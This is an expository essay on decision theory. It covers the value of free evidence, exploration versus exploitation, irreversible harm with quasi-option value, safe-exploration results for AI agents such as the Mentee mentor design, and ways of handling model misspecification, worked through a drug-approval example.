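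Someone who knew how the answers worked would realise that "teal or ochre" meant ochre. Ahmed and Salow argue that this kind of correction is not always possible. In their example, the single hand of an unmarked clock points in one of 60 directions, and at a glance you can judge its position only to within one place. If it points to 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and you will lose. If the hand points to an even number, you will make the opposite mistake. You could avoid the loss by noticing that your evidence was centred on 53, but then you would know the exact position, which you cannot learn from a glance.

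The example works only if you give the true position a probability below one half. If a glance made you 80% confident of the right position, looking would be worthwhile. According to Pettigrew, John Geanakoplos proved in 1989 that the theorem can hold even without its assumption about results, if three conditions are met: the evidence is always true, it rules out every case in which the agent would have lacked it, and two possible pieces of evidence never overlap unless one contains the other.

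### Imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk

Some agents cannot assign a single probability to a hypothesis. Wheeler imagines someone who thinks the probability that Germany will win the next football World Cup could be anything from 10% to 90%. This person can accept a bet or pay €0.50 to avoid it. The bet wins €1 if Germany wins and a fair coin lands heads, or if Germany does not win and the coin lands tails. Otherwise it loses €1. Because the coin is fair, the probability of winning the bet is one half whatever Germany's chances are. The bet therefore has an expected value of zero, so accepting it is better than paying €0.50.

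Suppose the person sees the coin first. After heads, the bet wins if Germany wins, and after tails it wins if Germany does not. In either case, the probability of winning the bet could be as low as 10%. An agent that judges each option by its worst possible expected value now rates the bet at −€0.80 and pays the €0.50 instead. It can foresee this, so it would rather not see the coin. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under plausible existing decision theories. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that agents who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information.

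One kind of risk aversion has a similar effect. In a problem Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Expected utility theory allows for ordinary caution, because an extra pound can matter less to someone already rich, but no assignment of utilities produces both preferences.

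Both problems can be run with 100 tickets, 89 of which pay the same whichever option you take. Suppose you can find out before choosing whether you hold one of those 89. If you hold one, your choice makes no difference. If you don't, both problems become the same choice, between £1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million. Whichever you would then prefer, it conflicts with your original preference in one of the two problems, and in that problem you would rather not find out.

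### Real exceptions or hidden costs?

Wheeler argues against the traditional view that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve a hidden cost of learning. On that view, a plot summary that spoils a novel is not free. A commenter on Schwarz's post similarly argues that reading a novel is a different act when you already know the ending. Schwarz nevertheless calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false".

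For the novel, the disagreement is mostly about words, because everyone agrees that the reader should avoid the summary, and a calculation with the right utilities gives the same answer. Pettigrew subtracts the disutility of gathering evidence from the evidence's value, even where that disutility varies between states of the world. But Savage pointed out that subtraction is not always enough. Blowing a fuse to test it matters a great deal if you were about to install it, but not at all if you were about to throw it away. In such cases, the agent must recalculate the utility of each action after the test.

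A hidden cost is much harder to find in the World Cup case. Seeing the coin doesn't change the bet or its payoffs, and the loss comes entirely from what the agent will choose afterwards. Wheeler concludes that the theorem applies much less widely than many decision theorists think. A defender of expected utility can reply that the decision rule is at fault, since it leads the agent to pay €0.50 after either result to escape a bet it was happy with before. Bradley and Steele take a middle position. They favour theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require the agent to avoid it.

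Ahmed and Salow argue that "look before you leap, if looking is free" sounds like a platitude but depends on disputed assumptions about perception and rational choice. They do not claim that expected utility theory is wrong, or that the appeal of free evidence can settle the dispute about risk. Evidence can move your beliefs away from the truth as well as towards it, and theories that allow more risk aversion may give that danger a different weight.

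They propose a weaker principle, that a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent can do this without learning the answer, for example by programming a computer to place one bet if a coin is silver and another if it is not. The available plans always include doing the same thing whatever the answer, so having the choice of plans cannot leave the agent worse off by its own standards. The principle requires only that the agent rank its options consistently, and it holds in both the clock and the Allais cases.

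An agent that misreads its evidence, or does not maximise expected utility, may therefore do better by fixing its plan before looking. The person in the World Cup example could commit to the bet before seeing the coin and would then lose nothing by looking. Before running the test, a regulator that expects to overreact to a flag could likewise commit to the best response to each result.

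## What if you can learn only by acting, or cannot undo a mistake?

The laboratory test puts no patient at risk. Often no such test exists, and you can find out what an action does only by taking it. For example, a rare side effect may not show up until thousands of people have taken the drug. Each use of the drug then helps or harms a patient now and also provides evidence for later decisions.

Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploiting means taking the action that looks best on current beliefs, while exploring means taking one that looks worse because of what it may reveal. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on an unfamiliar track. The best plan is to brake a few times early to find out how slippery the track is, even though this slows the first run.

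The most informative action may be one that will probably fail. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) studies an AI assistant that suggests edits for a user to accept or reject. The assistant doesn't know how large a change the user is able or willing to check. A tiny edit reveals little about this because checking it takes almost no effort, and a huge edit reveals little because almost any user would reject it. In the paper's model, the most informative edit is of intermediate size, and the user is more likely to reject it than accept it. An assistant that only tries to get its next suggestion accepted won't suggest such edits.

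### The drug over two periods

Suppose the regulator decides twice, and any use of the drug in the first period reveals whether it is harmful before the second decision. The second decision is then worth 9 on average, as it was with an error-free test.

| First decision | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited approval | 3.4 | 9 | 12.4 |
| Refusal, with evidence from elsewhere | 0 | 9 | 9 |
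| Refusal, with no evidence | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Full approval | −11 | 9 | −2 |

The evidence from elsewhere might be another country's experience. Limited approval does best because it reveals as much as full approval at much less risk and benefits patients in the meantime. A regulator that knew the truth from the start would average 18, so not knowing it in the first period lowers the average by 5.6.

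Limited approval was already the best choice for a single period, so the prospect of learning doesn't change the choice here, but it does if the probability of harm is 30%. Limited approval then loses 1.8 on average in the first period, so a regulator deciding only once would refuse. Over two periods, however, limited approval followed by the best choice yields an average of −1.8 + 0.7 × 10 = 5.2, while refusing twice yields 0.

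If p is the probability of harm, starting with limited approval is worth 16 − 36p over two periods. This is better than refusing twice whenever p is below 44%. For a single decision, the limit was 23%.

### Making beliefs part of the state

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a problem with many steps. It specifies the possible states, the available actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. The Bayes-adaptive version adds the agent's beliefs to the state. A regulator that gives harm a probability of 10% is then in a different state from one that gives it 47%, even if the drug and the patients are the same. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the approach to work on "dual control" in the 1960s and credits this formulation to Duff in 2002.

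The value of being in state s with beliefs b is

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) × V(s′, b′) ]

Here R is the immediate reward and P is the probability of moving to state s′, both averaged over the hypotheses using the beliefs b. After taking action a and seeing s′, the agent applies Bayes' rule to b to get the new beliefs b′. The discount factor γ sets how much the agent values a reward one step later. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation for when the agent already knows the rewards. For limited approval of the drug, with γ = 1, the equation gives 3.4 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 12.4.

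Learning has value in the equation because b′ appears in the value of the next state, where an agent with better information can make a better choice. There is no separate bonus for curiosity, so optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only where that raises expected future returns, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.

*EUBRL* (2025) describes a common shortcut, the mean MDP, which averages over the hypotheses but leaves out the value of learning because it plans as though beliefs will never change. With a 30% probability of harm, this shortcut predicts a loss from limited approval in both periods, so the regulator refuses twice and gets 0 instead of 5.2. The regulator would update its beliefs if evidence arrived, but would never act to obtain any. Dearnaley's complaint that maximising the mean leaves out investigation applies to this shortcut but not to the full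 calculation.

### Why exact solutions are rarely computable

The drug example is easy because only three beliefs are possible, 10% at the start and then either 0% or 100%. Most problems have far more. Suppose a process has five states, any of which can follow any other, with unknown probabilities. The agent's beliefs depend on how often each state has followed each other state. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the number of reachable combinations of state and beliefs grows fivefold with each step, to about 95 trillion after 20 steps. Some histories lead to the same beliefs, which reduces the total, but an exact plan still needs an action for every remaining combination.

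Complexity theory suggests that no method will remove the difficulty in general. An unknown model is one kind of hidden state, and planning over a fixed number of steps with a partly hidden state is PSPACE-complete, according to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026). This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in a reasonable time, though particular cases can be easier.

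Finding the policy that does best in the worst of several possible environments requires no prior, but it is also PSPACE-complete. If there is no final step and the agent discounts later rewards, the general problem with hidden states is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

Agents therefore approximate. One popular method, Thompson sampling, picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, then updates the probabilities and picks again. This would work poorly for the drug, because it would never choose limited approval, which is not the best action under either hypothesis. If refusal brought no evidence, the method would average about −2.8 over the two periods. Thompson sampling is better suited to problems where a single mistake does little harm and there are many chances to correct it.

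Another method adds to each action's expected reward an estimate of what learning its true value would be worth. The estimate covers only one step ahead, so the method has the same weakness as the regulator that never started the laboratory test because it judged each run separately.

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, estimate the full solution by simulation. Their program draws a model from the agent's current beliefs, plays out one possible future under that model and records the total reward. It repeats this up to 10,000 times before each move, mostly trying the actions that look promising. With unlimited simulations, it would converge on the exact solution. On one standard maze it scored 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier method they tested. On a ten-by-ten grid, the scores were 32.7 and 21.8.

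Other methods also reduce the computation. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) merges similar beliefs, which makes the problem smaller but loses some accuracy. *VariBASed* (2026) describes training neural networks in advance to approximate belief updates, so that the heavy computation happens once and each later decision takes little.

### When use causes irreversible harm

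In the two-period example, the regulator could stop the harm by withdrawing the drug. Now suppose that even limited use of a harmful drug in the first period causes damage of 200 in the second, whatever the regulator does by then. Starting with limited approval is now worth 3.4 + 9 − 0.1 × 200 = −7.6, while refusing as evidence arrives from elsewhere is still worth 9. Waiting is best whenever the delayed damage exceeds 34, because the expected damage then outweighs the 3.4 gained by treating patients early.

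Waiting is worth 9 only because the regulator expects evidence to arrive. If it planned as if none would, it would value waiting at 3.4. The difference of 5.6 is the quasi-option value of waiting. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published separately in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when its value might become clearer later.

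Ignoring quasi-option value can lead to the wrong decision. If there is no delayed damage, but limited approval is binding for both periods once given, approving now is worth 6.8. Waiting is worth 3.4 if no evidence will arrive and 9 if it will. A regulator that ignored the chance to learn would approve now, even when evidence will arrive and waiting is better.

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the quasi-option value is again 5.6, but the value of information is only 2.2, because without the evidence the regulator would approve immediately and get 6.8 instead of 9.

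### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

Arrow and Fisher's argument is about an all-or-nothing choice in which only development is irreversible, but precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that money spent on equipment with only one use is hard to recover. A government considering a special factory to make a safer version of the drug has a reason to delay building it if it may soon learn that the original is safe.

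The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that when the first decision is a matter of degree, expecting to learn more later can justify either more caution or less. Suppose a town must decide how much water to save for next summer, when drought will strike one of two farms. The affected farm will need 4 units and lose crops in proportion to any shortfall. To protect the crops fully, the town must save 8 units if it has to divide the water before it knows which farm is affected, but only 4 if it will know in time. Expecting to learn therefore allows the town to use more water now, even though that use is irreversible.

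Epstein's condition concerns how the value of saving one more unit depends on the beliefs the town will hold when it divides the water. Better information is a reason to save more if that value is a convex function of those beliefs (a curve that bends upwards), and to save less if it is concave (a curve that bends downwards). If it is neither, the effect can go either way. A fifth unit is valuable to the town when either farm might be affected but worthless when the town knows which one is, so the curve bends downwards and the town should save less.

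Whether waiting is best therefore depends on how the evidence will arrive, as well as on whether the action can be undone. In the original two-period example, the evidence came from using the drug, so the prospect of learning made the regulator more willing to approve it.

### Agents that try everything

The regulator knew what kind of harm to fear, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know which actions are irreversible. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic. This means the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

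Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does about as well as is possible from its current position. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent has permanently lost the ability to bring about its own destruction, which for an advanced agent in the real world would mean losing many other abilities too.

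The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the agent has tried some sequence of actions a number of times and then stops. There is a possible environment that behaves exactly like the real one up to this point, but gives maximum rewards forever if the agent tries the sequence once more.
2. The agent's experience cannot rule this environment out, and the agent must do well in every possible environment. It therefore has to keep returning to the sequence.
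3. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero.

The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximum rewards forever, because an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring. Even without this assumption, the theorem's conclusion holds for the known agents that meet the standard.

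One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

Oddly, an agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, as Leike and Hutter (2015) had already pointed out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Once it is trapped, it has no better option, so whatever it does counts as optimal.

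The theorem is a strong argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal, but it does not apply to every agent that explores. An agent that maximises expected reward under its prior can decide that further exploration is not worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent returns to the first action permanently and accepts a 1% chance of missing something better.

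### Agents that never explore

An agent that stops exploring may also be wrong and never find out. Leike and Hutter show how bad this can get with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every environment that a computer could simulate and acts to maximise its expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that AIXI may explore to gain information, because its goal includes future rewards, and that no computer could run it.

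Whether the agent explores depends on its prior. For an arbitrary policy, Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward forever after any deviation. Suppose this environment has 99% of the weight. Deviating then has an expected value of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent will keep following the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While it does, this environment and the normal one predict the same observations, so the evidence never reduces the 99%.

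In one example, an agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. It keeps to a policy that gets one in three right, even though random guessing would get half right.

Leike and Hutter chose this prior to cause trouble, and few people would hold one so extreme. But ordinary pessimism can have a similar effect. A regulator that gives the drug a 50% probability of being harmful expects to lose 2 by starting with limited approval, so it refuses in both periods and never discovers that the drug is safe. With a third period, it would expect to gain 3 from limited approval and would try it. Adding periods can overcome this kind of pessimism, but not the dogmatic prior, because under that prior the punishment continues through every added period.

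The main exception is ergodic environments, where an agent that looks further and further ahead approaches the best possible performance because no mistake is permanent.

Extra exploration would correct the bias of a bad prior. But BayesExp, the agent Leike and Hutter discuss as an example, must sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it is among the agents that Cohen and colleagues show will be destroyed or incapacitated. To explore safely, an agent needs some knowledge of which mistakes it could survive, and it cannot get all of that knowledge by trial and error.

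### Safer ways to learn

One remedy is for the regulator to allow a smaller trial. Suppose a trial a tenth the size of limited approval has a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of all the harms, including the delayed damage of 200. The total is then 0.34 + 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.34, compared with −7.6 for limited approval and at most 3.4 for refusing without other evidence.

Starting with a small trial works only if the trial can reveal the problem and does less harm than a large one. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial with 100 patients has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and it takes about 3,000 patients to reduce that chance to 5%. A live vaccine that could spread from person to person might do as much damage in a trial with ten patients as in one with ten thousand.

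Another remedy is to learn from someone who already knows what to avoid. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. They prove that Mentee defers to the mentor less and less often, because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, and that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

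In a test on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden rewards and inescapable traps, Mentee had a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

The guarantee covers only exploration. If Mentee generalises badly from what it has seen, it may still destroy itself while doing what it believes is best. The mentor must also be safe to imitate. A mentor who can recognise danger could instead veto risky actions, which interferes less with the agent. But Cohen and colleagues argue that a mentor may avoid some dangerous actions merely because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and would not recognise the danger if the agent proposed them.

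Parents use a mixture of these methods. They arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can survive most mistakes, such as a fall that breaks an arm, and learn from them.

The regulator might learn without the risk of acting by using indirect evidence, such as animal studies, records of similar drugs or computer simulations. A simulation can show what the regulator's hypotheses imply, but it can't show which of them is true unless it draws on outside data. Evidence from similar drugs helps only to the extent that they resemble the drug in question.

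The regulator could also wait for another country to try the drug. In the example with delayed damage, waiting is worth 9 to a regulator if another country goes first, but going first with limited approval is worth −7.6. If every regulator reasons this way, none of them approves the drug and none gets the evidence.

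## What happens when the true model is not among those considered?

If the drug is deadly only when taken with a common painkiller, both of the regulator's hypotheses are false. Having no true hypothesis among those considered is called misspecification.

### Small and large worlds

Savage approached the problem through two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". He used the first to mean deciding in advance what you will do in every possible case, as the regulator did when it assigned an action to each test result. He did not mean gathering evidence before acting, as the proverb might suggest. He used the second to mean dealing with one limited problem at a time.

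Taken literally, "look before you leap" would mean choosing one plan for the rest of your life, covering every state the world might be in. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He proposed isolating a small world, a simplified problem with few enough possibilities that you can plan for all of them. He had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

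In one of Savage's small worlds, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Inspecting the egg is one of the three acts the cook chooses among, so "look before you leap" covers both averaging and observing first.

The cook may also not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette. Savage's answer is to add that question to the problem, which then has four states instead of two. Bayesians usually answer worries about ignorance this way, by listing the possibilities they are unsure about and giving each a probability. This works only for questions the cook can think to ask.

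A small world can also mislead when it seems complete. Savage showed that choices within one can satisfy all his axioms and still imply the wrong probabilities. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely next summer, and a convertible is worth 3 units more than no car if it is sunny but only 1 unit more if it rains. If a convertible is treated as a prize of fixed value in the small world, a person's bets to win one would imply a 75% probability of sun. Savage thought such a mismatch was unlikely to fool anyone, but he could not find a usable test for it and called this "ground for caution".

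In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore argues that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds and that economists are wrong to apply it everywhere. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, he defines a large world as one in which you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them.

Binmore starts from the fact that Savage's axioms require choices to be consistent with each other but do not require beliefs to be accurate. On his reading, you arrive at a prior by imagining every course that events might take, asking what you would believe after each, and adjusting the answers until they are consistent. Only then can a single prior and Bayes' rule reproduce all the answers, and applying the rule is mere bookkeeping. If something happens that you never imagined, you have not done this work for it, and the axioms give you no reason to keep updating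 the old prior.

This goes somewhat further than Savage did. He ridiculed planning a whole life at once, but he recommended cutting large problems down to small ones and applying the theory there. His son uses the same proverbs in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), a defence of the axioms against John Kay and Mervyn King, whose book *Radical Uncertainty* attacks their wide use in economics and finance. A Bayesian can admit that every practical list is incomplete and still work with the best one available. Binmore himself does not object when similar priors have worked well in similar cases. The harder problem is finding out that the list has failed and deciding what to do then.

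### How evidence can favour the wrong model

More observation does not necessarily help. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a gambler considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% or 90% of the time, and thinks them equally likely. On each toss the gambler can bet 1 at even odds on heads or tails, or stay out. Before any tosses, the gambler's average probability of heads is 60%, which happens to be right, so the gambler bets on heads and gains 0.2 per toss on average.

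Now the gambler watches 100 typical tosses, with 60 heads and 40 tails. The odds in favour of the 30% hypothesis become

(0.3/0.9)⁶⁰ × (0.7/0.1)⁴⁰ ≈ 150,000 to 1

The gambler switches to tails and loses 0.2 per toss. Watching more tosses makes matters worse, because after 1,000 typical tosses the odds exceed 10⁵¹ to 1.

The theorem that free evidence cannot lower expected utility does not guarantee that evidence will help when the true model is missing from the list, because expected utility is an average over only the listed hypotheses. Before watching, the gambler would have calculated that learning the coin's bias would raise the expected gain from 0.2 to 0.6 per toss.

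The true figure of 60% is exactly halfway between 30% and 90%, so it may seem odd that the evidence favours one so strongly. The reason is that tails has a probability of only 10% under the 90% hypothesis, so each tail counts heavily against it. Statisticians measure how far a model is from the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵧ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the true probability of outcome y and q(y) is its probability under the model. The divergence is 0.192 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.311 for the 90% hypothesis. The difference of 0.119 accumulates with every toss, so after 100 tosses the odds are e^11.9, or about 150,000 to 1, in favor of the 30% hypothesis.

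Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even if all of them are false. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to much more complex models, showing that the posterior gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. So updating does find the closest model on the list. But "closest" refers to how well a model predicts the tosses, and the closest model may still recommend the wrong bet. (An AI system whose list of possible goals omits the real one faces a similar problem, which a later section takes up.)

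Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the two hypotheses are 30% and 70%, which are equally far from the truth. If 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads, which is quite ordinary, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 in favour of 70%. With 45 heads, the same odds favour 30%. A gambler who keeps watching will become almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and so on forever.

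### Checking the models against the data

Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, but the gambler can also calculate how probable the data would be if the leading hypothesis were true. If the coin landed heads 30% of the time, the probability of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses would be about one in two billion. After this check, the gambler would stop betting on tails and look for another hypothesis.

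However, a check finds only the kinds of fault it is designed to detect. Suppose a machine makes the coin repeat the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads, tails. A gambler who had moved to the hypothesis that heads comes up 60% of the time would find nothing wrong with the number of heads, though someone who noticed the pattern could win every bet.

Given enough data, a check will also reject models that are good enough to use. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, quote the statistician George Box on this point: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the number of heads in 100,000 tosses will typically be more than six standard deviations from the number expected of a fair coin, but a gambler who treats the coin as fair gives up only 0.02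 per toss.

After a check fails, you still have to find a better model. Binmore suggests keeping your old probabilities where they still apply and giving each newly recognised event a range of probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others, and you discover that the others are a mixture of black and white in unknown proportions. The probability of red is still one third, but the probability of white could be anything from zero to two thirds. Binmore would value a bet on white using a weighted average of those two limits, but you have to choose the weight.

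The main limitation of a check in the drug case is that it needs data, and the regulator will see nothing unusual until patients start taking the drug with the painkiller.

### Keeping some probability in reserve

The gambler could instead set aside a probability of 1% before the first toss for "some other bias", spread evenly over every bias from 0 to 100%, and divide the rest between the original two hypotheses. After the same 100 tosses, the odds would be about 540,000 to 1 in favor of "some other bias" over the 30% hypothesis, and the gambler's probability of heads on the next toss would be about 60%. If the gambler had set aside only one in a million, the odds would still be 53 to 1.

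This works because the gambler can calculate how probable the tosses would be under each of the missing hypotheses. "Something nobody has thought of" assigns no probability to any observation and provides no utilities to average, so you cannot use Bayes' rule to decide when to believe it or include it in the average.

The regulator can still work out how bad the unknown would have to be to change its decision. Suppose it reserves a 2% probability for neither of its hypotheses being true, and let u be the average utility of limited approval in that case. Refusal is still worth 0, and limited approval is worth 0.98 × 3.4 + 0.02 × u, which is positive unless u is below about −167, more than eight times as bad as the −20 for a harmful drug. With a reserve of 20%, limited approval would lose to refusal if u were below −13.6. The decision can therefore depend heavily on the size of the reserve,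 which the regulator could estimate from how often past drugs caused unforeseen kinds of harm.

### Planning for the worst

Worst-case choice does not require a single prior. Abraham Wald, and later Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, studied the rule of choosing the action with the highest minimum expected utility across a set of models or priors. If the regulator thinks the probability of harm could be anything from 5% to 20%, limited approval is worth at least 0.8 and is better than refusal. If the upper limit is 30%, the worst case falls to −1.8 and the regulator refuses. The decision depends on the upper limit of the range, however large the benefits would be in the middle.

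The rule also gives no protection against a model missing from the set. If the gambler's two hypotheses were a 30% and a 40% chance of heads, a bet on tails would have an expected gain of at least 0.2 under either, and even the most cautious gambler would take it and lose. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make the general point that planning only for the worst model on the list does not allow for the list itself being wrong.

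They therefore distinguish "structured" models, which have some scientific or substantive motivation, from "unstructured" ones, which are simply other ways the probabilities might be. The unstructured models form a "protective belt" around the list. In its most tractable form, their rule gives each action a the value

V(a) = minₚ [ EU(a under p) + k × D(p ‖ nearest listed model) ]

You can picture an opponent who chooses the probabilities p to hurt you as much as possible but faces a penalty, scaled by k, for moving away from your list of models. If k is infinite, the opponent has to stay on the list, and the rule becomes ordinary worst-case choice. If k is close to zero, only the worst possible outcome matters. With a single listed model, the rule is a form of robust control, which Hansen and Sargent (2001) brought from control theory into macroeconomics.

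Suppose the gambler's list contains only the 30% hypothesis, so a bet on tails appears to be worth 0.4. With k = 5, the rule lowers this value to 0.31, and the gambler still bets. If k is below 1.18, the value is negative and the gambler doesn't bet. This avoids an average loss of 0.2 per toss if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but misses an average gain of 0.4 per toss if the 30% hypothesis is right.

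Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their rule from two rankings of the available actions. The first places one action above another only if it does better under every listed model, after allowing for errors in that model. This leaves many pairs unranked. Since the decision-maker must choose something, the second ranks the remaining pairs by placing a certain outcome above an uncertain one.

Caution of this kind can go too far. Hansen and Sargent warn that attending only to bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in more normal conditions. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, add that if you allow for too many ways a model could be wrong, you may have little useful to say about the decision. Someone has to choose k, and the rule so far includes no method for choosing it.

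### Letting the evidence set the level of caution

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes that k should depend on how well the listed models have fitted the past. Let m be the average misfit per observation:

m = (1/n) × ln(best likelihood under any model / best likelihood under a listed model)

Here n is the number of observations, and "any model" means any in a much broader comparison set, which for the coin could include every possible bias. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, m is 0.192 if the listed biases are 30% and 90%. Lanzani's rule sets k = c/m, where c is a constant. When the listed models fit well, m is close to zero and k is so large that the agent maximises expected utility. When they fit badly, k falls and the agent becomes more cautious. The agent also keeps a posterior over the listed models and averages their adjusted values, whereas the basic rule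 of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues takes the minimum.

With c = 0.2, k is 1.04 after the 100 tosses, and the gambler stops betting on tails. In Lanzani's version of the example, with hypotheses of 40% and 90%, a gambler who maximises expected utility ends up losing 0.2 per toss indefinitely, even though not betting would cost nothing.

The rule limits such losses because, in the long run, m approaches the divergence between the truth and the closest listed model. The imaginary opponent can always choose the true probabilities, at a penalty of k times that divergence, which comes to c. An action's adjusted value can therefore exceed its true average by at most c. So if the agent prefers a risky action to a guaranteed payoff, the risky action will average no more than c below the guarantee.

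Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, the rule can meet two standards at once when one listed model is clearly the closest to the truth. The agent gets at least almost its best guaranteed payoff even if its models are wrong, and almost the best possible payoff if they are nearly right. Neither expected utility maximisation nor robust control with a fixed k meets both standards.

An agent that reacts too weakly to misfit ends up acting on the closest wrong model without caution, like the original gambler. One that reacts too strongly, perhaps because it expects small samples to match long-run frequencies, ends up permanently planning for the worst case.

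Even an agent that reacts by the right amount may never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models fit well while its policy is cautious. The bank becomes less worried that its models are wrong and adopts a more aggressive policy, but then the models fit badly and it retreats. Lanzani argues that this pattern matches the record of monetary policy. It is also a weakness, because a model's success under a cautious policy may be poor evidence of how it will do under an aggressive one, and the agent's worry rises only after the failures have begun.

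### Plans that do tolerably well across many models

Planners dealing with floods, water supply or climate change often cannot agree on any probabilities. Hansen and Sargent describe this kind of "deep uncertainty" as a lack of confidence in how we represent the probabilities that matter for policy. One response is robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They simulate the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, identify the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They look for a plan that gives acceptable results across a wide range of conditions, even if another would do better under the most likely ones. The revised plan often includes warning signs to watch for and responses prepared in advance.

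The regulator might combine limited approval of the drug with a register of deaths and an automatic halt if there are too many. If this plan is worth 5 when the drug is safe and −4 when it is harmful, it beats refusal whenever the probability of harm is below 56%, compared with 23% for limited approval alone. The plan could also limit the deaths from the painkiller, even if the regulator does not have the right hypothesis, because the halt depends on the number of deaths, whatever their cause.

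The simulations still come from models, so thousands of runs can all leave out the same thing. Analysts must also decide which scenarios to include and what counts as tolerable. If leaving out one far-fetched scenario would change the recommendation, they have to judge whether that scenario is plausible enough to matter, which is much like giving it a probability.

### Does unawareness defeat expected value?

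A more radical view is that for some purposes no remedy is good enough. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) applies this view to people who want to do the most good impartially, counting everyone their actions will ever affect. The argument has three premises.

1. To prefer action A to action B on these grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
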